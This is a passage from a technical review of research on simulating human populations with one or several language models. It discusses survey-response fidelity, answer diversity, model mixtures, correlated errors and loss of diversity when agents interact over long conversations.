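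Much of the difference from the Singapore result comes from the prompts. Lam and colleagues supplied only demographic facts. Ku and colleagues supplied each respondent's answers to 28 other survey questions, chosen so that some were closely related to the target questions, and also told the model how the population's answers were distributed. Much of the variation in the predictions could therefore come from real people's answers, which an evaluator inventing customers for a new product would not have.

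The averages also hide large errors in both directions. When asked whether a strong leader who ignores parliament would be good, the three models gave answers with 32 to 46 percent of the human standard deviation. When asked whether Taiwan should become independent or unify with China, gpt-oss-120b gave answers that varied 24 percent more than the human ones, but only 28.2 percent of them matched the corresponding person's answer on the 11-point scale.

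### Whether the simulated people resemble real ones

Simulated respondents could have the right spread of answers on every question and still be unrealistic, because each respondent's answers might not fit together. Kumagae and Kaneko test this with the respondent coverage gap, which compares complete sets of answers and is close to 1 for a second human sample. They calculated it for six models on two American surveys, using 100 questions from each. Each model generated 100 respondents for groups defined by facts such as sex and age.

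The models were compared with two programs. The first, a very simple one, fills in each answer separately, based on how often people in the human group gave each answer. It ignores connections between questions, so some of its respondents believe in heaven but not in God by chance. The second, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are correlated.

| Source of the simulated respondents | Coverage gap, World Values Survey | Coverage gap, American National Election Studies |
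|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.199 to 1.275 | 1.277 to 1.370 |
| Six language models, answer frequencies corrected | 1.126 to 1.150 | 1.178 to 1.232 |
| Independent draws | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 1.091 |

Under the main settings, all six models did worse than the independent draws, a weak baseline, on both surveys. Both programs had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the human answers, while the language models received only a profile and a few of their own earlier answers. Fitting the programs to a separate set of people barely changed the outcome, except that Llama-3.3-70B then tied with the independent draws on the election survey. An evaluator without human data couldn't run either program.

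Correcting the models' answers to match the human answer frequencies on every question brought their scores below those of the independent draws, but not below the copula's. So the models get both the frequency of each answer and the combination of answers within one simulated person wrong.

Different models also fail in opposite ways. On the election survey, simulated respondents from Gemma 4 12B, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B stayed close to some real people and missed others, with off-support ratios of 0.84 to 0.94. GPT-5.4-nano, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b had ratios of 1.14 to 1.21, so some of their respondents were unlike anyone in the human sample. Kumagae and Kaneko did not test mixtures. Combining the two groups of models might cover people whom the first group misses, but the unrealistic respondents from the second would remain in the population.

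Larger samples reduced the gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones, three open models still had gaps between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while the independent draws reached 1.003. By extending the trend, Kumagae and Kaneko estimate that the models would need 500,000 to 700,000 respondents per group to reach 1, but they offer this only as an indication of scale. Varying the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 changed a model's gap by at most 0.033.

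When each prompt included all of a respondent's earlier answers instead of up to three, the gap fell for every model on both surveys. Gemma 4 12B then beat the independent draws on the World Values Survey, and Llama-3.3-70B did so on the election survey. The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also beat the draws very slightly on the election survey. No model beat the copula in any setting.

### Asking one model for the whole distribution

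All these experiments collect one answer per simulated person and then pool the answers. The alternative is to ask the model once what share of the population would choose each option, which requires no second model and no personas.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* compared the two methods on 100 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center. When GPT-4o answered each question once as each of 100 personas, the pooled answers had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real results. This distance is the share of answers that would have to change to match those results. When GPT-4o was instead asked for the distribution in a single request, the distance was 0.22. Drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question did not improve the pooled result (0.48), so the wrong mix of personas doesn't explain the difference.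 Three small open models showed the same pattern. Qwen3-8B, for example, had a distance of 0.47 with pooled answers and 0.24 with a single request.

Asking a model directly for the distribution of answers works better because it does not depend on random draws. Suppose a model estimates that 60 percent of a group would agree. If it gives the more likely answer every time, 100 separate calls produce 100 agreements, a distance of 0.4 from its estimate. If it is asked for the distribution, it can write down 60 and 40. Asking for a list of answers works for a similar reason. When GPT-4o had to produce answers in stated proportions, lists of 20 were within 0.05 of the target, but a "list" of one failed just as single answers did. The lists came out in almost the same order each time, so the model was evidently composing a sequence with the right proportions rather than drawing at random. GPT-5.4,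 Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three other newer models showed the same contrast for stated proportions but not for survey questions.

The direct request depends on the model's knowledge of the population. But even on the 25 Pew questions where GPT-4o's descriptions were least accurate, the direct request was more accurate than pooling, with a distance of 0.34 compared with 0.49.

*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) made a similar comparison using characters based on 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey. In each of 20 runs, 40 characters separately chose among fixed reactions to a scenario, and the same model also directly estimated the distribution for the whole population. The most popular reaction received 69 percent of the characters' choices on average, but 36 percent in the direct estimate. The characters agreed most when one reaction was plainly the sensible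 one, which fits the pattern in Singapore. The experiment included no human reactions, so it can't show that 36 percent is the right figure.

Özkan also compared both methods with real Turkish survey answers. In three model families, asking for the distribution reduced the total variation distance by 0.07 to 0.10, but the spread went from too small to too large. The standard deviation rose from 40–56 percent of the human figure to 126–137 percent. Then narrowing the distribution while preserving its mean reduced the standard deviation to 111 percent of the human figure.

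A model may also produce a direct estimate by recalling published results. When Özkan asked for the outcome of a past national election, the estimate was within 0.05 of the official result, whereas pooled characters gave the largest party 88.0 percent of the vote instead of 42.6. The election took place before the end of the model's training data, so Özkan treats the accurate estimate as recall. Estimates for some Pew questions could also be recall. Direct estimates have been tested least on new products and rules that nobody has yet been polled about, which is where evaluators would most want to use them.

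### Why a distribution cannot run a simulation

A distribution gives the share of people who choose each answer, but not which agent gives it or what else that agent believes. Kumagae and Kaneko drew each agent's answers independently, one question at a time, and the coverage gaps stayed above 1 even when they drew from the true human frequencies.

Özkan's solution is to assign the answers to characters. One model call produces the distribution of answers for a scenario, and a program then gives each character an answer based on both the overall shares and how well each option fits the character's profile. This keeps the totals realistic and connects the answers to the personas, and it needs only one call per scenario, however many characters there are.

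Asking a model for a distribution of actions doesn't extend easily to agents that interact. A forum agent's next action depends on the posts it has just read, which are written during the simulation, so the evaluator would need a new distribution for every active agent at every step. If 30 of 100 agents are active at each of 100 steps, that takes 3,000 requests, which eliminates the saving in requests. The program would also need a list of possible actions to assign shares to, and nobody can list every comment an agent might write. Özkan therefore still recommends societies of separate agents for studying interaction.

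If each agent has to produce its own answers, an evaluator can also vary the prompt while keeping the same model. The experiment on Pew questions randomly changed the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona from one agent to the next. This reduced the distance from the real results from 0.46 to 0.36 with no extra calls. In a smaller test, changing only spacing, punctuation and the opening words achieved just 13 percent of that improvement. The added variation was partly realistic, since the differences between Democratic and Republican personas moved closer to those between real Democrats and Republicans.

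The weakness of this method is that an agent's opinion depends partly on the order in which it saw the options. If the program shuffles them again at the next step, the agent may contradict itself. Keeping the same wording for each agent might prevent that, but the experiment covered only single answers. Since varied prompts cost nothing extra, a mixed-model population should have to outperform a single model with varied prompts, not just one with a fixed prompt.

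## Experiments that pool independent answers from different models

The simplest way to test a mixed-model population is to have each agent answer alone and then pool the answers. The agents can't influence one another, so any added diversity comes from the models. Two large studies did this, one with survey questions about values and one with a word-listing task. In both, the mixtures remained less diverse than real people, but their results seem to conflict on whether a mixture can beat the best single model.

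### Five countries and 18 models

In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated one respondent each from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. The prompt named the country, asked for answers based on its typical cultural values, and gave no other details. Eighteen models from six families each played all five respondents, and each agent answered 223 questions from the World Values Survey.

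To measure diversity, Xu and colleagues number each question's options in order. If two agents give answers xₖ and yₖ to question k, the distance between them is

D(x, y) = 100 × √( Σₖ (xₖ − yₖ)² / Σₖ Δₖ² )

where Δₖ is the largest possible difference on question k, such as 3 for a question with four options. The distance is 0 if the agents agree on everything and 100 if they take opposite extremes on every question. Suppose the Brazilian agent answers three four-option questions with 1, 2 and 4, and the Chinese agent answers 3, 2 and 3. The differences are 2, 0 and 1, so the squares add up to 5 out of a possible 27, and the distance is 100 × √(5/27), or 43. A population's diversity score is the average distance over all pairs of agents. Five agents form ten pairs.

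For the human comparison, Xu and colleagues treated each country as one respondent who gives that country's most common answers. The five countries scored 44.07. When one model played all five, the scores ranged from 20.44 for Qwen2.5-32B to 36.12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and averaged 28.75. Newer models were not reliably more diverse. GPT-5.4 scored 25.06, below the older GPT-5 mini (31.43) and GPT-4o mini (25.46).

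The human score is a rough benchmark, because comparing countries by their most common answers can exaggerate or hide differences. If 51 percent of people in one country and 49 percent in another agree with a statement, the two countries count as opposites, although their people hardly differ. The score also ignores variation within each country.

Xu and colleagues then scored all 18⁵ (about 1.89 million) possible assignments of the 18 models to the five countries. Because the agents answer separately, 90 completed questionnaires, one for each combination of model and country, are enough to calculate every score. The researchers also measured alignment, a form of fidelity, by how close each agent's answers were to the most common answers in its country.

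They highlight three mixtures, each compared with a nearby single-model population. The most diverse mixture scored 1.65 points higher on diversity than its comparison population, and the best-aligned one scored 1.51 points higher on alignment. The third scored higher on both, by 3.18 points on diversity and 1.21 on alignment. If the most diverse mixture was compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored about 37.8 on diversity, which closes roughly a fifth of the gap between the best single model and the human score.

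### The best mixture and the average one

These mixtures are the best of 1.89 million assignments. That total includes the 18 in which one model plays everyone, so the best assignment could not have scored below the best single model. The result shows what an evaluator could gain by searching through every mixture, rather than what a typical mixture would give.

Xu and colleagues plot the distribution of the mixtures' scores but don't report the average. That average is probably higher than the one for single models, because a model that leans one way when it plays one country is likely to lean the same way when it plays another. Suppose model A answers a question with 4 as a Brazilian and 3 as a Chinese respondent, while model B answers 2 and 1. Within each model, the two countries are 1 apart. If A plays Brazil and B plays China, they are 3 apart, and if the models swap countries, they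 are 1 apart. The difference averages 2 across the two mixtures, twice that of either model alone.

The alignment scores matter too, because this extra difference comes from the models and not from the countries. In the mixture that gained on both measures, the agents were further apart from each other but closer, on average, to the countries they represented, so the added diversity was probably not just a difference in the models' leanings. The best-aligned mixture has a simpler explanation. Alignment is an average over agents, so it is highest when each country is assigned to the model that simulates it best. An evaluator with survey data from each country could find that assignment by checking 90 questionnaires.

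Random variation complicates these comparisons. To estimate it, Xu and colleagues had each of nine models play five Chinese respondents, who should ideally have given identical answers. Scores on the main diversity measure ranged from 4.57 to 15.21, with an average of about 10. Xu and colleagues report the low end as 6.98, but that figure belongs to a second diversity measure.

If random variation is similar for all countries, the square of a measured score is the sum of the squares of the real and random distances. A score of 28.75 with random variation of 10 then corresponds to a real distance of √(28.75² − 10²), or about 27, rather than the 18.75 that subtracting 10 points would give. Even random variation of 15.21 would lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only from 36.12 to 32.8. Most of the measured diversity is therefore real, but a correction of 2 to 3 points is as large as the gains from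 mixing. Searching for the highest score also favours models whose answers vary a lot at random, and questionnaires that were unusual by chance. Running the winning mixtures again with fresh answers would show how much of their lead was luck, but Xu and colleagues report no such test. The most common answers in a large human survey contain much less random variation, so the real gap between models and people is probably wider than the measured one.

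### More countries, shared answers and a public budget

Xu and colleagues ran three further tests, all on single-model populations. In the first, they had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each play 19 countries. Among all 11,628 possible groups of five countries, the most diverse group scored between 29.2 and 35.5, depending on the model. The choice of countries made some difference, but most groups scored between 20 and 30. Xu and colleagues then varied the group size from 2 to 19 and compared the most diverse simulated group of each size with the most diverse human one. The relative gap between them grew with group size.

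In another test, agents saw the other four agents' answers to a question before answering it themselves. After one round, diversity had fallen in all six models tested, by 1.27 points on average, which is most of what the most diverse mixture had gained. It did not return to its original level in any model within five rounds. Xu and colleagues had considered that contact with outsiders might instead make agents emphasise what is distinctive about their own culture, as social identity theory predicts for people. The instruction that agents could take the other answers into account may have encouraged them to converge, and they had no opportunity to argue.

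The last experiment tested whether value diversity affects a group's decisions. Claude Opus 4.7 played the agents in two groups of five countries, the least diverse and the most diverse. Each agent chose 4 of 13 public projects to fund, such as green energy, public safety cameras or a religious heritage festival, and repeated the choice 20 times, giving each group 400 votes. The less diverse group concentrated its votes on a few projects, while the more diverse group spread them over many more. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced the same pattern. Because the groups contained different countries, Xu and colleagues don't claim that diversity itself caused the difference. The experiment also doesn't show whether mixing models would have the same effect.

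### Words beginning with F

*Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (Qiu, Brisebois and Sun, 2025) does report the average mixture. It uses recordings of 106 English speakers who each had one minute to name as many words beginning with F as they could. The speakers averaged 17 words each and named 476 different words in total, of which 201 were each named by only one speaker. The most common word, "fun", came up 34 times.

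A model then played each speaker. The prompt gave the person's age, education and number of correct words, and asked the model to respond as that person might. Qiu and colleagues tested 34 models in 45 configurations, counting each setting for how much a model reasons before answering as a separate configuration. In 21 configurations, the number of words was off by at most five for every speaker. These configurations produced between 62 and 226 different words, with an average of about 117. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the most, with 226, followed by o3-mini with 193. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 74.

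Qiu and colleagues created 1,000 mixtures by taking each simulated speaker's answer from a randomly chosen configuration. The mixtures contained 179 different words on average, about 50% more than the average single configuration and more than 19 of the 21 configurations. Even the most varied mixture had only 214 words, fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and less than half as many as the human speakers.

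The average of 117 covers 21 configurations, whereas the mixtures drew on 33, so the two aren't fully comparable. Each of the other 12 had missed the requested number of words by more than five for at least one speaker. Qiu and colleagues removed those answers and kept the rest, but don't report how many different words each of the 12 produced. If these 12 were more varied than the 21, they account for part of the mixtures' lead.

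### Why more models added so few words

Qiu and colleagues attribute the limited gain to shared vocabulary. They measure it with the overlap coefficient, the number of words that two vocabularies A and B share, divided by the size of the smaller one:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

A coefficient of 1 means that the larger vocabulary contains every word in the smaller one. The average across all pairs of the 21 configurations was 0.74. At that level, two configurations with 120 words each would share 89, so the second would add 31. Adding the 62 words from Grok 4.1 Fast, the narrowest configuration, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 226 would contribute only 16 new words at the same overlap.

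The average among Anthropic's configurations was 0.90, with some pairs as high as 0.99, so several versions of Claude would make a poor mixture. The average among OpenAI's was 0.72, lower largely because of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose vocabulary differed most from the others.

Overlap alone can't explain the gap between the mixtures and people, though. The human speakers named 197 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 226 words, an overlap coefficient of 0.87, which is higher than the average between models. But they also named 279 words that Claude did not. A high coefficient can therefore mean that a small vocabulary lies inside a much larger one. The mixtures fell short because none of the models supplied enough of the rare words.

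The mixtures also used common words more often than people did. Qiu and colleagues fitted a curve in which a word's frequency is proportional to 1/rᵅ, where r is its popularity rank. The exponent α was 0.89 for people and averaged 1.29 for the mixtures. On these curves, people use the tenth most popular word about one-eighth as often as the most popular one, while a mixture with the average exponent uses it about one-twentieth as often.

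The experiment covers one letter in one language, and naming words for a minute is very different from writing a customer's complaint or a forum post. Studies of longer answers find that models also share ideas and phrases.

### Similar answers from different models

Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They compared the answers using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The *cosine similarity* of two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts are alike and close to 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.71 to 0.82 between answers from different models, depending on the pair. The average between answers from the same model was above 0.8 for 79 percent of requests. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

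These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers to the same request would normally be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this on part of the same data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They selected pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. Half of these pairs had a similarity above roughly 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent were above 0.8. A similarity of 0.75 between two models' answers may therefore mean little more than that both responded to the same request. But pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs, so some excess similarity remains.

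For each request, Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar answers, which came from about 8 different models on average. If every model had its own distinct style and ideas, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers picked at random would come from about 22 of the 25 models. The models' answers therefore overlap but still differ somewhat from one model to another.

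It is more useful for an evaluator to know how much diversity a pool of models adds to that of a typical model. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for 50 metaphors on each of 12 topics. They measured diversity as 1 minus the cosine similarity, averaged over all pairs, which equals the total variance of the embeddings. Average diversity across the topics was 0.19 within a model and 0.34 for the pool, so the pool was almost 80 percent more diverse than a typical model. By the variance formula for mixtures, the additional 0.15 came from differences between the models.

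However, much of this gain may be in style or length. For metaphors about time, pooling raised diversity from 0.144 to 0.301, but 80.5 percent of the pooled answers still compared time to a river. Five of the 15 models sometimes listed several metaphors while the others gave only one, and this difference in format would also move their embeddings apart. An evaluator who measures a mixed population only by embeddings could easily mistake differences in format for differences in what the simulated people think.

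Neither of these studies compared the models with people. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and a human group might favour it just as strongly. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compares 22 models with 102 people on three creativity tests: thinking of unusual uses for objects such as a fork, writing a chain of associated words, and listing ten unrelated nouns. The statistical comparison uses only one model from each of seven developers. A simulated population built this way, with a different developer's model behind every agent, would be about as mixed as a population can be.

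The models' individual answers were at least as original as people's, but they were more similar to one another. Short lists of words leave little room for differences in style, so this is stronger evidence of shared content than the metaphors are. Prompting for more creativity slightly increased the differences between models, but people still varied more. The models had no personas and date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap may be larger or smaller in current simulations.

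### When models make the same mistakes

A varied population can still have the wrong average, and averaging models that share a bias doesn't remove it. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested this with 16 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The models estimated what percentage of a population had chosen each answer to 961 survey questions. Bang and colleagues express a model's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose pooled answers would be equally accurate. This is the variance of a single person's answer divided by the model's average squared error.

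On this scale, the best model was worth 23 respondents and the best combination of models was worth 25. Combining all 16 models would have been worth 207 respondents if their errors had been unrelated. But when the best model was wrong by more than five percentage points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93 percent of the time. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a simulated result is right.

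Shared errors quickly reduce the benefit of combining models. If two equally accurate models have errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging their estimates is equivalent to having 2 / (1 + ρ) independent estimates. That is twice as many as one model provides when the errors are uncorrelated, but only 11 percent more at a correlation of 0.8. GPT and Claude models of comparable accuracy had correlations of 0.68 to 0.81, even though they come from different developers.

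Real answers improved accuracy far more than additional models did. On 246 recent American poll questions, the best model alone was about as accurate as a sample of 31 respondents. Combining it with 12 other models was equivalent to adding 1.5 respondents, while including the real results of three other questions from the same poll in its prompt was equivalent to adding 7. These figures measure the accuracy of estimated percentages, not the diversity of individual agents, so they don't contradict the gains in diversity from mixing models. But they suggest that an evaluator who needs correct totals should spend money on a few human answers before paying for more models.

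### Why the two main studies differ on mixing

Much of the apparent disagreement between the values survey and the word-listing task comes from which mixtures the studies compare.

| | Values survey: diversity score | Words beginning with F: number of different words |
|---|---|---|
| Average single model | 28.75 | about 117 |
| Average mixture | not reported | 179 |
| Best single model | 36.12 | 226 |
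| Best mixture | about 37.8, out of all 1.89 million | 214, out of 1,000 random ones |
| Humans | 44.07 | 476 |

Xu and colleagues searched every assignment, whereas Qiu and colleagues drew theirs at random. With 33 configurations and 106 speakers, a random mixture takes about three speakers from each configuration, so narrow models always make up much of it, and the 1,000 mixtures were all fairly close to the average. A search would have found an assignment with at least 226 words, because using Claude 3.7 Sonnet for every speaker is one of the options. Replacing some of Claude's more repetitive answers with those of other models would probably have raised the count further.

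The measures also respond differently to a second model. In the survey, two models that consistently choose neighbouring options add distance between agents, even if neither gives an answer that the other wouldn't, but in the word task, a second model adds nothing unless it names a new word. Mixing models will therefore tend to look better when an evaluator measures the distance between agents than when the evaluator counts different behaviours. The count may matter more for the telephone company, because its assistant failed on a mistake that no simulated customer had made.

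An evaluator rarely knows in advance which single model will be the most diverse. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of 18 in the values survey, but produced only 83 different words in the word task, well below the average. With a random mixture, the evaluator doesn't have to choose one model, and the mixture beat most of the single configurations in the word task. An evaluator who can measure each model on the task at hand may still do better with the best one.

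Neither study compared mixtures with a single model whose prompts vary, though the metaphor experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues provides partial evidence. They estimated how many independent directions the answers varied in, and the average for a single model was 17.4. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery raised this to 28.9, while pooling all 15 models with the plain request gave 43.7. That comparison is biased towards the pool, because 50 answers from one model can vary in at most 49 directions, while the pool had 750 answers. With the poet instruction, the same-sized pool reached 120.2, so a change of prompt and a mixture of models can reinforce each other. But when a language model labelled the idea behind each answer, the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

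## Experiments on interacting agents: whether diversity lasts

Pooled answers show how much models differ before their agents interact, but in most simulations the agents then read what other agents write. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, agents became more alike after seeing other agents' survey answers just once. Longer interaction can also make a group less diverse, but how much of the difference between models remains depends on the task and on what the agents see.

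### A guessing game with three models

*Very Large-Scale Multi-Agent Simulation in AgentScope* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of a mixed-model population. It ran 1,500 agents on AgentScope, a software platform for large simulations, using Llama3-70B, Qwen2-72B and Mistral's 8×22B model for 500 agents each. Every agent named a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two-thirds of the average, as in the game that Wu and colleagues cite.

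The target, two-thirds of the average, can't exceed 66.7, so a player who thinks one step ahead stays below that. If everyone does this, the target can't exceed 44.4, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0. But a player who expects the others to stop reasoning earlier should choose a higher number.

In the first round, agents on the three models named very different numbers. Agents on Llama named numbers around 33, which is two-thirds of 50. Agents on Mistral's model consistently named 0, and most agents on Qwen named numbers spread between 0 and 50. Two equal groups, one naming 33 and the other 0, would have a standard deviation of 16.5 even with no variation within either group. By comparison, when Pan and colleagues ran 1,000 agents on Qwen alone, raising the temperature from 0.05 to 1 only increased the standard deviation from 6.5 to 8.2.

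After each round, the program announced the winning number. Most agents then chose numbers close to it, with about 60 percent going lower, and by the final round almost all chose numbers near 0. In a second version, the agents running on each model formed a team whose number was the average of its members' numbers, and the program announced all three team numbers. By the second round, the members of each team chose similar numbers, except for some of Mistral's agents.

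This loss of diversity isn't necessarily a fault, because the game rewards players for going slightly below the last winning number. Pan and colleagues point out that the drift towards 0 agrees with earlier experiments on people, but they didn't test human players themselves, so their results don't show whether the agents converged at the same pace as people. The results do show that one shared piece of information can remove large differences between models within a few rounds. An evaluator who saw only the final round would conclude that the three models behave alike.

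### A thousand rounds without a task

Agents can also stay within a narrow range without being rewarded for it. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of three agents talk for 200 to 1,000 rounds with no topic, role or goal. The standard prompt gave each agent a name and described its surroundings as an infinite space without rules, where it could do anything, alone or with the others. The agents spoke in random order, in messages of up to 200 tokens (words or word fragments). Each agent's prompt also contained the recent conversation and older passages retrieved from its memory. Each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, played all three agents in three runs of 1,000 rounds.

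To track the conversations, Kong and colleagues cut each run into intervals of ten rounds and turned all the text of an interval into one embedding. If eₜ is the embedding of interval t, then

within-run diversity = 1 − cos(eₜ, e₁)

*Within-run diversity* is the distance between the current conversation and its own beginning. *Cross-run diversity* is the average distance between separate runs at the same interval. If three runs all begin with greetings and end with plans for a garden, within-run diversity is high at the end but cross-run diversity is low. The reverse is true if one run is about gardens throughout and another is about chess throughout.

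Kong and colleagues also used the *Vendi score*, which estimates how many different texts a set effectively contains. The calculation starts from a table of the cosine similarities between all n texts, divided by n. The table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, add up to 1 and show how the variation is divided among independent directions. The score is

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Ten identical texts score 1 and ten unrelated ones score 10. Two texts with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, so they score about 1.75. Dividing the score by the number of texts, n, normalises it to a maximum of 1.

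In the last 200 rounds, the agents still introduced 0.7 new words per 100, about twice as many as random draws from each run's own word frequencies would produce. But the conversations stayed close in meaning to how they began. The distance between the last 500 rounds and the first ten averaged 0.192, with no clear upward trend over those 500 rounds. Kong and colleagues use the term *semantic collapse* for this combination of limited movement within runs and limited separation between them.

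"Collapse" is a strong word for this change. Within-run diversity starts at zero by definition, so a plateau shows only that a conversation has stopped moving away from its beginning, not that its range has shrunk. The Vendi score is better evidence of shrinking, and in samples of equal length it fell only from 0.716 in the first third of a run to 0.696 in the last third. In a separate analysis based on which words occur together, the number of effective topics per interval fell more, from 2.4 to 1.6. The conversations became narrower, but the size of the change depends a lot on the measure.

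Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of remedy, and none reliably made conversations broader while keeping them coherent. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased Phi-4's vocabulary about 36-fold, but its within-run diversity fell from 0.15 to 0.02, and the transcripts contained many incoherent fragments. Giving the three agents the biographies of three different scholars didn't help. Training a model to move away from what it had already said increased the distance between runs, but mostly because each run repeated a different kind of nonsense.

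### One agent from each of three models

One of the 13 remedies was a mixed-model population, with one agent each on GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4. The prompts, memory and temperature were the same as in the single-model groups. Kong and colleagues ran the mixed population three times for 200 rounds.

Within-run diversity was 0.011 lower than in the pooled single-model runs, with a standard error of 0.023, so there was no detectable difference. Cross-run diversity was 0.086 lower, with a standard error of 0.036. A separate comparison of diversity late in the runs put the mixture between the single-model groups:

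| Group of three agents | Late-stage diversity |
|---|---|
| All on Phi-4 | 0.405 |
| All on GPT-4-mini | 0.346 |
| One on each model | 0.249 |
| All on DeepSeek-V3 | 0.219 |

The three single-model groups average 0.323, so the mixture did worse than an evaluator would get on average by picking one of these models at random. Kong and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory, and three runs are very few for it. In a check on five models, cross-run diversity calculated from three runs had an average standard error of 0.066, not much smaller than the apparent loss from mixing. With six runs, the error was half as large.

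Applying this result to simulated populations also raises a more basic problem. Both main measures combine the text of all three agents before comparing anything, so neither shows how much the agents differ from one another. Suppose one agent always talks about cooking, another about football and the third about taxes. The group is varied in every round, but its combined text hardly changes, so its within-run diversity is close to zero. If every run has the same three characters, cross-run diversity is also close to zero. Evaluators who mix models usually want this kind of variety between agents.

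Other results from the same experiments suggest that models keep some of their differences. Kong and colleagues trained a simple classifier on short runs to recognise which of five models had produced a text, then applied it to the 1,000-round runs. It was right 97.4 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Its accuracy rose from 93 percent in the first 200 rounds to 99 percent in the last 200. The models' language also drifted in different directions, becoming more collectivist for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna and more individualist for GPT-4-mini and Phi-4.

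The classifier may have relied on style more than on ideas, and in these runs each model talked only to copies of itself. No one has tested whether a Phi-4 agent still sounds like Phi-4 after 1,000 rounds with DeepSeek and GPT. The evidence so far is that adding models doesn't keep a conversation moving to new subjects, but it's still unclear whether the agents in a mixed group stay different from one another.

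### How people's conversations compare

People also tend to stick to a subject, so agents' low diversity should be compared with that of human discussions. Kong and colleagues took six questions at random from AskReddit, a forum for open-ended questions, and gave each one to groups of three agents. They compared the first 20,000 tokens of each discussion with the same amount of text from the question's Reddit thread.

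| Source of the discussion | Average distance from its start | Normalised Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | 0.507 | 0.562 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.434 | 0.330 |
| GPT-4-mini | 0.407 | 0.244 |
| Phi-4 | 0.346 | 0.242 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.282 | 0.180 |

The Vendi scores come from sets of 20 short passages. On average, a set by Reddit users was as varied as about 11 completely different passages, and a set by the agents was as varied as about 5.

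Part of the gap exists because far more than three people write in a Reddit thread. A statistical adjustment for the number of contributors reduced the gap in Vendi score from 0.313 to 0.225 and the gap in distance from 0.140 to 0.126. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that this adjustment can't replace comparing three agents with three people. A thread sorted by time also jumps between separate chains of replies, which makes neighbouring passages less alike than in a single conversation.

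A larger comparison, with 2,000 Reddit threads not matched by topic, helps show when the gap arises. At the second message, the average distance from the first message was 0.690 on Reddit and 0.283 among the agents. At the 92nd message, the distances were 0.748 and 0.458. The gap was widest at the start and shrank from 0.41 to 0.29 by the end, so the length of the conversation can't explain most of the difference between the agents and people here.

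The matched discussions showed some sign that agents lose diversity over time. Between the first and last three-tenths of the text, the Vendi score rose by 0.025 for people and fell by 0.015 for the agents. These changes are small next to the overall gap of 0.313 between people and agents. An evaluator who wants a simulated forum to be as varied as a real one would therefore gain more from a better starting population than from preventing the later decline.

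### How a conversation could narrow itself

Kong and colleagues suggest that the narrowing comes from feedback. An idea that appears in many messages also appears in many later prompts, so the agents are more likely to repeat it. A rare idea soon drops out of the prompts and has little chance of returning. All of this happens through the text the models read, without any change to the models.

They looked for this in the transcripts by comparing the most common and the rarest tokens from each run's early rounds. By round 200, 92 percent of the common tokens were still in use, but only 17 percent of the rare ones were. This is weak evidence on its own, because in any long text a word used once often doesn't reappear.

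An analysis of the internal workings of a small model, Llama 3 8B, provides more direct support. Language models contain components called *induction heads*, which find earlier occurrences of the current word and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. Kong and colleagues replayed transcripts through the model and found 759 places where the conversation had previously continued in more than one way. The model's top prediction was the most frequent earlier continuation in 61 percent of these cases. The influence of earlier text also grew slightly over the run.

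Two further tests make it less likely that the conversations were narrow because the agents were too agreeable. Weakening Llama 3 8B's tendency to agree with others by 58 percent left the conversations as narrow as before. A single agent with nobody to talk to also moved away from its starting point at first and then levelled off. An agent's own earlier messages may therefore be enough to stop it from moving further. If so, agents on different models could each settle at a different point, which would preserve the variety between them.

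These conversations received almost nothing from outside. By contrast, a simulated customer has a broken connection to fix, and a simulated forum can receive news. Kong and colleagues did insert unrelated passages every 30 rounds, but this diverted the conversations only briefly. However, the program didn't save these passages in the agents' memories, whereas an event in a realistic simulation would stay there and affect later behaviour. So the experiment probably underestimates how much a steady supply of events could help.

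### When agents read each other's full solutions

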